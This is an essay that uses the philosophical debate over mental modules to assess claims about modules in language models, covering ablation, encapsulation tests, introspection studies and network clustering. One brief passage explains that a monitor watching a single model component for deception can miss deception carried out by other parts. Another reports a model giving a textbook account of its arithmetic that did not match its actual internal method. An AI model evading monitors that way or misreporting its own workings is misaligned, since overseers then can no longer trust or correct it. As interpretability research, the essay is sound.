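# What the debate over mental modules teaches about finding modules in neural networks

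## What a mental module is, and what is claimed about modules in neural networks

In cognitive science, a module is a part of a mind that does a distinct job with some independence from the rest. Colour vision, face recognition and speech comprehension are common candidates. The idea is older than the word. Philosophers since Aristotle have divided the mind into faculties such as perception, memory and will, and towards the end of the 18th century the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall proposed faculties for single subjects such as music and mathematics (Samuels 2026, *Modularity*). The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the idea in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Philosophers, psychologists and neuropsychologists (who study how brain damage affects the mind) have disagreed ever since about what makes something a module and what evidence would reveal one. Researchers who study the insides of artificial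 neural networks now use the word too, mostly for parts of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) conclude that these models "develop the same modular organization that characterizes the human brain", one of the boldest recent claims about modules in neural networks. They gave six models 46 short tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about people, and reasoning about physical objects. For each task, they estimated which of the model's neurons, its smallest working units, mattered most to the answer and kept the top 0.1%. The overlap between two tasks' top neurons (those in both sets as a share of those in either) averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When they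 disrupted the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains.

Whether these figures are evidence that the models contain modules depends on the definition of a module. They are good evidence if a module is a part that matters much more to one kind of task than to others. But if a module must also be unable to use information stored in the rest of the model, they are not evidence either way, because neither measurement tests for that. The degree of overlap also matters, since even two tasks from one domain depend mostly on different neurons. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that they share a little under a quarter of their members.

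Other researchers use the word "module" more freely. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of a small model into 10, 15 or 20 "function modules". With 10, there is one large module for algorithmic programming, and with 20, it splits into several. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) labels one group of units a "German Translation Module" and another a "Veracity-Check Module".

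*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) applied a stricter test, looking for neurons with more than 60% of their total activity across four domains in just one of them. Among 939,008 neurons in three models, none passed when the domains were academic subject areas such as biomedicine or the humanities. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons passed. These results may not contradict those of Han and colleagues, because the two studies used different models, domains, ways of picking neurons and standards for counting a part as separate. The argument over which standard to use began in the debate about minds.

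### Fodor's nine features

Fodor listed nine features of mental modules. The examples here come mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025).

1. Domain specificity: the system handles a narrow range of subject matter, such as colours or faces.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever its input arrives, so that a native speaker of English cannot hear English as mere noise.
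3. Limited central access: the rest of the mind receives the result but not the intermediate steps, as when a listener grasps what a sentence means with no awareness of having analysed its sounds.
4. Speed: it finishes within about half a second.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it processes its input, it cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: its results are cheap to compute and fairly general, closer to "dog" than to "proton".
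7. Fixed neural architecture: particular brain circuits carry it out.
8. Characteristic breakdown: damage to it produces a specific deficit, such as the loss of face recognition alone.
9. Characteristic development: it matures on an inborn timetable that is much the same in every child, as language does.

Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of the listed features "to some interesting extent", with some features counting for more than others. He declined to turn the list into a definition. The 1983 book describes encapsulation as perhaps the most important aspect of modularity. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) went further and called encapsulation "an essential property", but still treated the module as a "cluster concept" whose other features only tend to accompany encapsulation.

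The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Whatever part of the mind computes their apparent length evidently has no access to that knowledge. Encapsulation also helps explain some of the other features of modules. A system with less information to consult has less to compute, so it can be fast and use little computation.

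### Rival definitions

Others took one item from the list and made it the whole definition, or threw most of the list away.

Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, proposed that a cognitive system is modular if and only if it is domain-specific. Whether a module has any other feature is then a question for experiment. For example, a system that handles only faces would still be a module if it turned out not to be innate or encapsulated.

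In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its functional specialisation, meaning that it is organised to do one job well, whatever information it uses. They draw an analogy with the body. Skin, the liver and the aorta are all specialised structures, but no checklist of abstract features covers them all, because the form of each follows from what it does. So a mental system can be slow, or open to outside information, and still be a module. Their position is easy to confuse with Coltheart's, but the two can be separated by an old distinction between having one job and having one subject matter. A general faculty of judgement, for example, has one job but judges politics and geology alike. Barrett and Kurzban do hold that specialised systems end up domain-specific, but by "domain" they mean any class of inputs with a common form, which need not be a subject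 in the everyday sense.

Carruthers, a philosopher who defends a very modular picture of the mind, arrived at the shortest list. In a 2006 book, Carruthers removed encapsulation, Fodor's central feature, along with shallow outputs, speed and innateness. That left at most five of the nine features: domain specificity, automatic operation, association with particular brain structures, inaccessibility to the rest of the mind, and dissociability, meaning that damage can impair the system while sparing others. The same book then dropped domain specificity and automatic operation, and loosened the association with brain structures so that modules may share parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up what remains as dissociability and inaccessibility.

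### How much of the mind is modular

How theorists define a module is tied to how much of the mind they think is modular. Fodor held that perception and language are modular but thinking is not, a view the encyclopedia calls modest modularity. He argued that belief formation cannot be encapsulated, because anything a person knows might bear on what they should believe next. Massive modularity is the view that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning and decision-making. Its defenders are mainly evolutionary psychologists, who expect natural selection to have produced many specialised mechanisms. Carruthers also argues from design that a complex system can evolve only if selection can change its parts one at a time.

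Some positions fall in between. Carruthers's earlier essay *Moderately Massive Modularity* allows for a central arena of conscious thought that is not itself a module, in which the language system combines the outputs of many modules. The opposite extreme from massive modularity, according to Samuels, is the view that the mind is one undifferentiated neural network, which the psychologist Steven Pinker mocked as "connectoplasm".

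The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the people who find modules everywhere mean something weaker by the word. Carruthers acknowledges that massive modularity would not be remotely plausible if "module" meant what Fodor meant. Han and colleagues make a similar claim about language models, since three of the four domains they studied are kinds of reasoning, where Fodor expected to find no modules. Their evidence could support that claim only in the weaker sense of "module".

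### Why the debate stalled

In one experiment, people heard a sentence in which the first sound of a word was missing, either "the *eel was on the axle" or "the *eel was on the orange". They filled the gap to make "wheel" in the first case and "peel" in the second. Suppose two psychologists accept this result and every other result about speech perception. The first, who follows Fodor, says it shows that speech perception draws on what the listener knows about axles and oranges, so it is not encapsulated and therefore not a module. The second, who follows Barrett and Kurzban, replies that the system is plainly specialised for turning sounds into words, so it is a module whatever information it uses. Further experiments on listeners would not settle this, because the two disagree about what counts as a module.

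The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants have systems of "core knowledge", which are domain-specific and encapsulated but may differ from Fodor's modules in other ways. Butterfill (2007) points out in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?* that researchers have presented core knowledge as a rival to Fodor's modules, as an addition to them and as a new description of them, and that only stipulation decides which it is.

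Butterfill's deeper complaint is that a list of features explains nothing. The example is a study in which disoriented rats found their place again from the geometry of their surroundings and ignored other landmarks, which rats use for many other purposes. The experimenter explained this by proposing a module for spatial location that takes in only geometric information. But if "module" simply means "encapsulated process", the explanation does little more than name the finding. The same complaint applies to a label such as "German Translation Module" unless something more follows from it, such as a prediction about what will fail when the part is missing.

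Colombo argues in *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* that researchers used the word "module" in different senses and often argued at cross-purposes. They also hadn't said how closed to outside information a system must be to count as encapsulated, how narrow its inputs must be to count as domain-specific, or how many jobs it may do before it stops being specialised. Colombo thinks the lack of an agreed method for finding out whether a system is a module was more damaging. The question had also become entangled with a dispute about evolution, since many theorists defined a system's function by the problem it solved for human ancestors, which is very hard to establish.

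Researchers disagree about whether the debate rests on a confusion over words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) that one side was talking about functional specialisation and the other about encapsulation. Egeland (2024) answered that most defenders of massive modularity also require domain specificity, and that some of their opponents make it the main criterion. If Egeland is right, there is still a real question about how much of the mind consists of parts with a restricted subject matter.

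### The parts of a language model

Artificial networks remove some of these obstacles, but not the vagueness. They have no evolutionary ancestors to speculate about, and an experimenter with access to a network can record or change any number inside it.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number set during training and fixed afterwards. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, which varies with the network's input. A neuron here is a single unit between the network's input and its output.

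Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes for philosophers. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list for each position in the text passes through the network's layers along its own path, called the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, for example from the subject of a sentence to its verb. Every layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. The neurons of a transformer are usually the units inside these MLP blocks.

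All the components communicate through the residual stream. Each one reads from the stream and adds its result back, so if the stream holds x and a component computes f(x), the stream then holds x + f(x). In principle, every later component can read what an earlier one wrote. In practice, an attention head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the stream, meaning a limited set of its directions, so two heads can both use the stream without reading or changing each other's information.

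Researchers describe how a model does a task by representing the model as a graph, with components or neurons as the nodes and the flow of information as the links. A circuit is a small part of that graph that is said to account for the model's behaviour on the task. Induction heads are a standard example. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favour "sat". An induction head is a fair candidate for a module by Barrett and Kurzban's standard because it has one clear job, but a poor one by Coltheart's because it works on any subject matter.

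Researchers usually find out what a part does by ablation, which means removing the part's contribution and seeing what goes wrong. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which keeps the usual level of activity but removes information about the present input. A third common method substitutes the value that the part takes on another input. Suppose a model has read "The keys on the table" and is about to produce "are". If replacing a neuron's value with the one it takes on "The key on the table" shifts the model towards "is", the neuron was helping to carry the information that the subject is plural.

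Han and colleagues relied on this third method because a neuron may never output zero in normal use, so a failure caused by setting it to zero may be poor evidence of what the neuron normally does. They got similar results with the other two methods. Armstrong and colleagues did set activations to zero, but subtracted the effect of silencing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Both precautions matter, but ablation can still mislead because one neuron often helps code several unrelated things.

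Large models have too many neurons for anyone to ablate each one separately on every task. Han and colleagues therefore picked out their top neurons by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a replacement without carrying it out. A neuron's score is a product:

(activation on the original input − activation on the alternative input) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in that neuron changes the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. A neuron scores zero if it reacts to plural nouns but doesn't influence the verb, or if it influences the verb but reacts identically to "key" and "keys".

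### Which features carry over

Some of Fodor's features, such as innateness, have no clear counterpart in such a system. Engineers fix the overall design beforehand, but training normally starts from random weights. A standard transformer's design does not assign tasks to particular heads or neurons, so any division of labour among them is learned. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. Their designers build in separate blocks and a router that sends each token to a few of them, though training still determines what each block does. Barrett and Kurzban's definition also needs some adjustment, because it treats a part's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The nearest equivalent in a network is the contribution to better predictions that led training to shape the part as it did.

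Speed does not carry over to neural networks either. Every token passes through the same layers in the same order, so there is no division between fast perception and slow thought. A model that writes out its reasoning takes longer on a hard problem, but the whole model takes longer. Mandatory operation has a counterpart, but it is too easy to satisfy, since every neuron in a standard transformer computes a value for every token whether or not the value is useful. It is unclear what counts as a shallow output, even in people.

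The remaining features are easier to apply to neural networks. One can test encapsulation by changing information elsewhere in the model and checking whether the part's output changes. Domain specificity can be measured by the range of inputs on which a part is active, or on which it affects the model's output. Ablation is analogous to brain damage, and copies of a model saved during training show the order in which abilities appear. Limited access depends on how much of a part's internal working later components can read.

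Location is a more awkward case because the order of neurons within an MLP block is arbitrary. Shuffling them along with their weights would not change the model's behaviour. A neuron's location can therefore mean its layer, but hardly anything more precise. Armstrong and colleagues found that the neurons that favour a particular language or code were scattered so widely that every group of 128 neighbouring neurons contained some, but which neurons count as neighbours depends on that arbitrary order.

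Carruthers's argument from design provides another criterion that suits networks well, separate modifiability. Two processes meet it if each can be changed without changing the other. Engineers often try to change language models in this way. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) surveys methods that first find the parts of a model with most influence on some behaviour and then intervene on them. An older example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single fact in GPT-2, an early language model. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) illustrates ROME with an edit that makes Florida the capital of France. The edit succeeds only if the model's other information about France and Florida stays the same.

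Removing a dangerous ability requires another kind of independence, because the ability must be separable from useful ones. The name researchers give a set of neurons is a poor guide to what else depends on them. When Armstrong and colleagues silenced the neurons that favoured computer code, accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they silenced the same number of neurons at random. Removing those neurons to stop a model from writing malicious programs would also have made it worse at these word problems.

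Monitoring is perhaps the most demanding case. A developer who watches one part of a model for signs of deception, for example, has to assume that the model cannot deceive without using that part. If other parts can do the same work, the monitor may miss the deception.

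## Informational encapsulation in minds and in transformers

Informational encapsulation, the feature of modules that mattered most to Fodor, is also the hardest to apply to language models. An encapsulated system processes its input using only that input and the information it stores itself. Fodor's example was the system that works out the grammatical structure of speech. It can use the sounds that reach the ear and its own stored grammar, but not the listener's ideas about what the speaker is likely to say.

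The definition works only if a system's input is different from the information it draws on. Otherwise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, every system would trivially count as encapsulated. Carruthers adds that encapsulation does not limit what a system takes in. A face-recognition system that accepted only faces would be domain-specific, but it would not be encapsulated at all if it drew on everything its owner knows about who is likely to be at a party. Carruthers also treats encapsulation as a matter of degree, since a system may have access to more or less information.

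Encapsulation is a stronger condition than cognitive impenetrability, a term from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, though the two are easy to confuse. A system is cognitively impenetrable if a person's beliefs and desires cannot directly influence how it works. An encapsulated system also cannot use information from the other senses. Strictly speaking, the Müller-Lyer illusion shows only impenetrability. Knowing that the lines are equal doesn't make them look equal, but the part of the mind that computes their length might still use information from touch or hearing. Inaccessibility, which Fodor listed as limited central access, is a separate property that limits what information gets out of a system.

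The illusion also shows only that the visual system is impenetrable to belief at a given moment. Western adults are more susceptible to it than adults elsewhere, some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune, and children are more susceptible than adults. According to the encyclopedia, McCauley and Henrich suggest that years of experience can change a visual system even if a person's current beliefs cannot. Language models call for a similar distinction. Training on text about every subject shapes all of a model's weights, so no part is cut off from world knowledge during training. Encapsulation concerns what information a part can use later, when the model processes a particular sentence.

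### Prinz's counter-evidence

In 2006 the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that perception and language, the systems Fodor thought were modular, are rarely encapsulated. Some of the evidence comes from one sense influencing another. In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". Other evidence comes from phoneme restoration. When a cough replaces the first "s" in "legislatures", listeners fill in the missing sound, apparently because they understand the rest of the sentence.

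Defenders of Fodor can answer both examples. Speech perception may be a single system that takes both sight and sound as input, in which case the McGurk effect involves no outside information. Listeners may also restore "legislatures" from a stock of English words that belongs to the language system.

Neither answer covers every case. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, and no plausible specialised system handles both flashes and beeps. The stock of words also doesn't explain why listeners hear the same sound as "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in one about an orange, since it contains both words. A defender could reply that the language system also stores which words tend to occur together. But the more a system's own store contains, the less it means to call the system cut off from everything else. The same problem arises for language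 models, which learn almost entirely from how words occur together.

In 2016 the psychologists Firestone and Scholl argued in *Cognition does not affect perception* that experiments said to show beliefs or desires changing what people see really show changes in judgement, memory or attention. In one such experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The effort may have made the target look farther away, or people may have judged it to be farther because it was harder to hit. When other researchers told participants to go strictly by how the target looked, the effect disappeared. Golfers who are playing well report larger holes, but that may be because they attend to the hole more closely, and things tend to look larger with attention.

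This reply raises the standard of evidence, because a change in someone's answer may come from a later stage than the process under study, or from a change in that process's input. It does not show that speech perception is encapsulated, since Firestone and Scholl were writing about vision. Clarke (2021) goes further in defending modules and, according to the encyclopedia, allows mental imagery to alter a perceptual module's input as long as it adds nothing to the module's own store of information.

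### Fodor's argument that belief is not modular

Fodor thought that encapsulation stops where belief begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument in steps, which in simpler words are these:

1. Central systems have the job of settling what a person believes.
2. Settling beliefs is a global process, in two senses explained below.
3. No encapsulated system can carry out a process that is global in these senses.
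4. So no encapsulated system can settle what a person believes.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So what settles a person's beliefs is not a module, and central systems are not modular.

The first sense of "global", which Fodor calls "isotropic", is that anything a person knows might be relevant to any question. Facts about plants could in principle bear on astronomy, and Carruthers describes a real case in which solar physics bore on the theory of evolution. The second sense, "Quinean" (after the philosopher W. V. Quine), is that the support for a belief depends partly on the whole set of beliefs it joins. For example, a theory may deserve acceptance because it makes the whole set simpler, and nobody can measure that by looking at a few beliefs at a time.

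The second step is open to doubt because it relies on a comparison between everyday thought and science. Carruthers objects that science is a poor guide to how one person thinks, because it is a social enterprise with a great deal of external support. But the argument still holds if everyday thinking is less global than science, as long as people can draw on knowledge from many areas when they consider a question, which is hard to deny. The third step is close to true by definition. The remaining step is the fifth, which Carruthers rejected.

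### Narrow-scope and wide-scope encapsulation

Carruthers distinguishes two ways of being cut off from outside information. A system has narrow-scope encapsulation, which is what Fodor meant, if it can draw on no outside information at all while it works. It has wide-scope encapsulation if there is at least some outside information that it cannot draw on. If A(x) means that the system can draw on an outside item x, the two conditions are:

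narrow-scope: for every x, not A(x)

wide-scope: not (for every x, A(x))

A system that settles beliefs could meet the wide-scope condition, so on this definition Fodor's argument no longer shows that central systems aren't modular. Carruthers wants some limit because a computation that had to search everything a person knows would never finish in time.

Wide-scope encapsulation is a very weak condition. A reasoning system that could consult everything its owner knew except one old telephone number would meet it. Prinz pointed out that such systems are unencapsulated in Fodor's sense. Samuels argued that even the computational reason for encapsulation fails, because a system can have access to a large store of information without searching all of it. Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, present defenders of modules with a dilemma. Its second half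 is that modules without encapsulation do less to explain why damage can impair one ability and spare another, since systems that rely on each other's information should often fail together.

Carruthers dropped Fodor's kind of encapsulation from the definition of a module, so Fodor's conclusion still stands for modules as Fodor defined them. The remaining disagreement is about whether systems with only the weaker kind of encapsulation should be called modules.

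### Why the residual stream blurs the line

A neuron's activation in a transformer depends only on its own weights and the numbers it reads from the residual stream. If everything it reads counts as input, the neuron is perfectly encapsulated. The same is true of every neuron in every transformer, even an untrained one with random weights, so we can't learn anything about a model by finding that its neurons are encapsulated in this sense.

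To avoid this result, one would have to separate the neuron's input from the information it draws on. This is often easy in an ordinary computer program, where a function receives its inputs when it starts and sends a separate request to a database if it needs more. A transformer's MLP neurons make no such request. Attention heads come closer, because they select earlier positions in the text and copy information from them, but that information comes from the same residual stream as everything else. Millière and Buckner compare the stream to an addressable memory. Because the stream is also the channel through which a component receives its input, that input is hard to distinguish from the information the component draws on.

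Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet". By the middle layers, the stream at the word "keys" may hold the fact that the word is plural along with facts that earlier layers have added, such as that keys open locks. Write the stream as a sum, n + k, where n carries grammatical number and k carries this other knowledge. A neuron with reading weights w receives

w · (n + k) = w · n + w · k

The knowledge has no direct effect on the neuron only if w · k is the same for every value of k. Even then, the knowledge may have affected n through an earlier component. Sparse connections between parts would limit such mixing, but the shared stream alone does not prevent it.

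Wide-scope encapsulation is no more useful here, because the transformer's design guarantees it. Information passes from lower layers to higher ones, so while the model processes a token, a neuron in layer 10 cannot use information that only layer 11 adds. Even a neuron in the last layer receives no input from its neighbours in the same block. Every component therefore lacks access to some outside information and counts as encapsulated in the wide-scope sense.

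It is more useful to define encapsulation relative to a part's job. An experimenter first states what the part is supposed to compute and which information it needs, then names a kind of information that should not affect its output. If changing that information alters the output while the needed information stays fixed, the part is not encapsulated against it. This makes encapsulation a matter of degree, as Carruthers wanted, and lets experimenters measure it.

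### A test on subject-verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement suits a test of encapsulation because it follows a simple rule: the verb's form depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, however odd the sentence's meaning. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a small circuit for agreement in Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion weights. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. One attention head in layer 13 carries this information to the position just before the verb, where eight more neurons make the agreeing form more or less likely.

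They measured agreement by a gap, the logarithm of the probability of the right verb divided by that of the wrong one. On sentences like "The key to the cabinet", the average gap was 3.48. Mean ablation of the circuit reduced it to 0.76. The circuit's necessity is the share of the gap that disappears:

(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

They then gave the circuit the activations it has on "The keys to the cabinet" while the model read "The key to the cabinet". The gap moved to −2.29, so the model now preferred "are". Changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48. The circuit's sufficiency is the share of that full change which the swap produced:

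(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

An experimenter could test encapsulation by keeping the grammatical number of a sentence's subject fixed while varying the sentence's meaning. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" could become "The keys to the raindrop", which is still plural but makes little sense. A harder test uses phrases whose grammar conflicts with the facts. "The moons of Earth" needs "are" even though Earth has one moon, and "The moon of Mars" needs "is" even though Mars has two. Like the Müller-Lyer illusion, these phrases test whether a process keeps giving its usual answer when the rest of the system has information that contradicts it.

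A change in the model's choice of verb would not settle the matter. Plausibility could affect the final probabilities through some other route while leaving the agreement circuit untouched, much as a judgement can change while vision stays the same. So the experimenter should look inside the circuit. Yao and colleagues found that the layer-13 head does its work on agreement through just one of its 256 output dimensions. If a is the value in that dimension, a simple measure of leakage is

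|a(plural, plausible) − a(plural, implausible)| / |a(plural, plausible) − a(singular, plausible)|

A score of 0 would mean that plausibility doesn't affect the signal, and a score of 1 would mean that it affects the signal as much as grammatical number does. The experimenter could then swap the circuit's activations between a plausible and an implausible sentence with the same grammatical number. If the circuit is encapsulated against plausibility, the swap should barely affect the verb.

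How the verb is scored also matters. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) tests whether models have a separate system for language, using tasks like agreement. It scores agreement by subtracting the probability of non-agreeing verbs from that of agreeing ones. If an odd sentence halves both probabilities, from 30% and 1% to 15% and 0.5%, the difference falls from 29 points to 14.5, which looks like a loss of grammatical ability. But the ratio stays at 30 to 1, so the difference in log probability correctly shows no change.

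The test also needs controls. Swapping "cabinet" for "raindrop" changes the word as well as the plausibility, so the experimenter should check how much the signal changes with an equally plausible word, such as "drawer". The experimenter also has to keep the sentence structure the same. Yao and colleagues found that their circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb, although an adverb has no grammatical number and need not make a sentence less plausible.

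Researchers can also leave the words alone and change the information inside the model. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, an early transformer. They found the directions in its activations that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one, then moved the activation at the verb toward the "inside" or "outside" side. They used the effect on agreement errors to test whether the model relies on clause boundaries to choose a verb. Repeating the procedure with plausibility instead of clause boundaries would directly test encapsulation.

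### What is known about meaning and grammar in language models

Few studies test encapsulation in language models directly. Work on modules in these models, including that of Han and colleagues, mostly measures specialisation. Some related results are still informative.

The circuit in Pythia-1b has worked well on sentences with different meanings. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia text, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%, close to the figures for the artificial sentences that Yao and colleagues used to find it. It also worked for most new subjects and verbs. The results would probably be less consistent if agreement depended heavily on what a sentence was about. But most natural sentences are plausible, so they are a weak test of the circuit.

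The closest study to the test above concerns grammaticality in general. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, examined 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal representations of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the averages as a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The probes' accuracy differed only slightly between plausible and implausible sentences.

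Li and Kim also checked whether their probes were detecting how probable a sentence was instead of whether it was grammatical. When they built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. Probes built on one kind of grammatical error succeeded on 56% of grammatical tests, but also on 11% of tests about other properties, such as plausibility and truth. Li and Kim conclude that the probes detect mostly grammaticality, mixed with a more general signal of how acceptable a sentence is.

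This gives some support to the view that grammar is fairly well insulated, but the evidence is indirect. A probe can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. Li and Kim also applied their probes to the final hidden layer, after most of the processing is over. Plausibility could influence earlier steps and leave little trace in that layer.

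Language models make agreement errors when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), a plural noun in the middle of a sentence such as "The slogan on the posters were" made the wrong verb about 2.4 bits less surprising, or roughly five times as likely. Sentences with the correct verb showed no such effect overall. The interfering information is grammatical number and comes from the sentence itself, so these errors aren't failures of encapsulation. They are more like visual illusions, in which a system goes wrong using only the information it is supposed to use.

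The pattern of errors reported in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that models may rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics rather than a single general rule for agreement. If a model has partly learned which verbs follow which nouns, the agreement system's own weights could contain some knowledge of the world, because facts about the world affect how often words occur together. Fodor's definition would allow this, since a module may use its own store of information. Finding a module in his sense would therefore hardly settle whether grammar is independent of meaning.

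### What a model can report about its own workings

Carruthers kept inaccessibility in the definition of a module because he thought it follows from separate modifiability. If other systems used the details of how a module works, changing those details would mean changing the other systems too. According to the encyclopedia, this inference may not hold, because a monitoring system might work the same way whatever the details of the process it monitored.

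In transformers, one has to distinguish what later components can read from what the model can put into words. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Along one pathway the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Along another it found the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. It combined the two results to get 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

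The intermediate results were accessible to later components, since the model combined them to get the answer, but they did not appear in its explanation. The researchers think the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 1970s psychology experiments in which people similarly gave confident reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes. Still, a wrong explanation is weak evidence that the model could not access its method. It may have had some usable trace of the method and given the textbook answer because that is what people usually write.

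Later researchers looked for cases where models do report their internal states correctly. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, added a pattern representing some concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The models detected the change more often than chance. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect such a change without being able to identify the concept.

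A model that reports tampering with its activations may not have detected the tampering itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart. They seem to have detected that something was odd without being able to tell whether the text or an intervention had caused it.

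Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the model's initial representations of the words did as well as the model. Success at this task therefore does not by itself show privileged access, meaning access to internal states that an outsider with only the text would lack. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels so they no longer matched the text's meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

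Other results point the other way. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (how they would behave in a given situation), and that this ability arises in ordinary training. Binder and colleagues earlier found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model with the same information. Singh and colleagues accept that this shows privileged access, but point out that the model might simply be simulating what it would do, which would not require it to represent its own internal states. Similarly, a person can predict their own answer to a sum by doing the sum, without learning anything about how they add.

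Whether a model can report on its inner workings may depend on its training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained to report their own low-level internal signals, but leaves open whether models without that training have any privileged access to their internal states. To test this, it proposes training a second model to predict such a model's responses. If the second model did just as well, the first model's reports would give no reason to think it had privileged access.

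## Clusters in a network's connections and activity

One can also look for modules by measuring how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, which requires no prior idea of what any part does. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within their parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat evens out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms, so over a short period one can predict a cubicle's temperature from its own room alone.

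Near-decomposability is a looser condition than encapsulation, because it allows any kind of information to pass between the parts as long as its influence is weak. It also doesn't specify what the parts do, so it helps to distinguish structural modularity from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if its connections form groups that are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other, and functionally modular if its parts do different jobs. Structural modularity is easier to measure, since it requires only the weights, but it may not be a reliable sign of functional modularity.

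### Two ways to score a division

Take two triangles joined by a single edge, which makes six nodes and seven edges. The natural division puts each triangle in its own cluster. The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up the share of each cluster's connections that lead outside it:

n-cut = sum over clusters of (weight of connections leaving the cluster / total weight of connections at its nodes)

The total counts a connection once for each end that lies in the cluster. Each triangle has three internal connections with two ends each, plus one end of the connection that joins the triangles, so its total is 7. Only the joining connection leads outside, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. A lower n-cut means the clusters are more separate. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connections that lead outside, here 1/7 or 14%.

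The other common score is Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced to find communities in networks of all kinds:

Q = share of connections inside clusters − share expected from pairing the connection ends at random

Six of the seven edges lie inside a triangle. Each triangle has half of all the connection ends, so random pairing would put a quarter of the edges inside each triangle, or half in total. Q is therefore 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. A higher Q means a more modular division, and putting every node in one cluster scores 0. Moving the node at one end of the joining edge into the other triangle's cluster worsens both scores, raising the n-cut to 0.70 and lowering Q to 0.12.

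### From a trained network to a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied the n-cut to networks that classify images. Their procedure uses only a network's weights and ignores its activity:

1. Treat every neuron as a node. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, treat each filter's output as one node.
2. Join neurons in neighbouring layers by edges whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. A strong inhibiting connection then counts the same as a strong exciting one.
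3. Divide the nodes into a chosen number of clusters, usually 12, with as low an n-cut as possible. Finding the very best division would take too long, so they used spectral clustering, which gives each neuron coordinates that place strongly connected neurons close together and then groups the neighbours.
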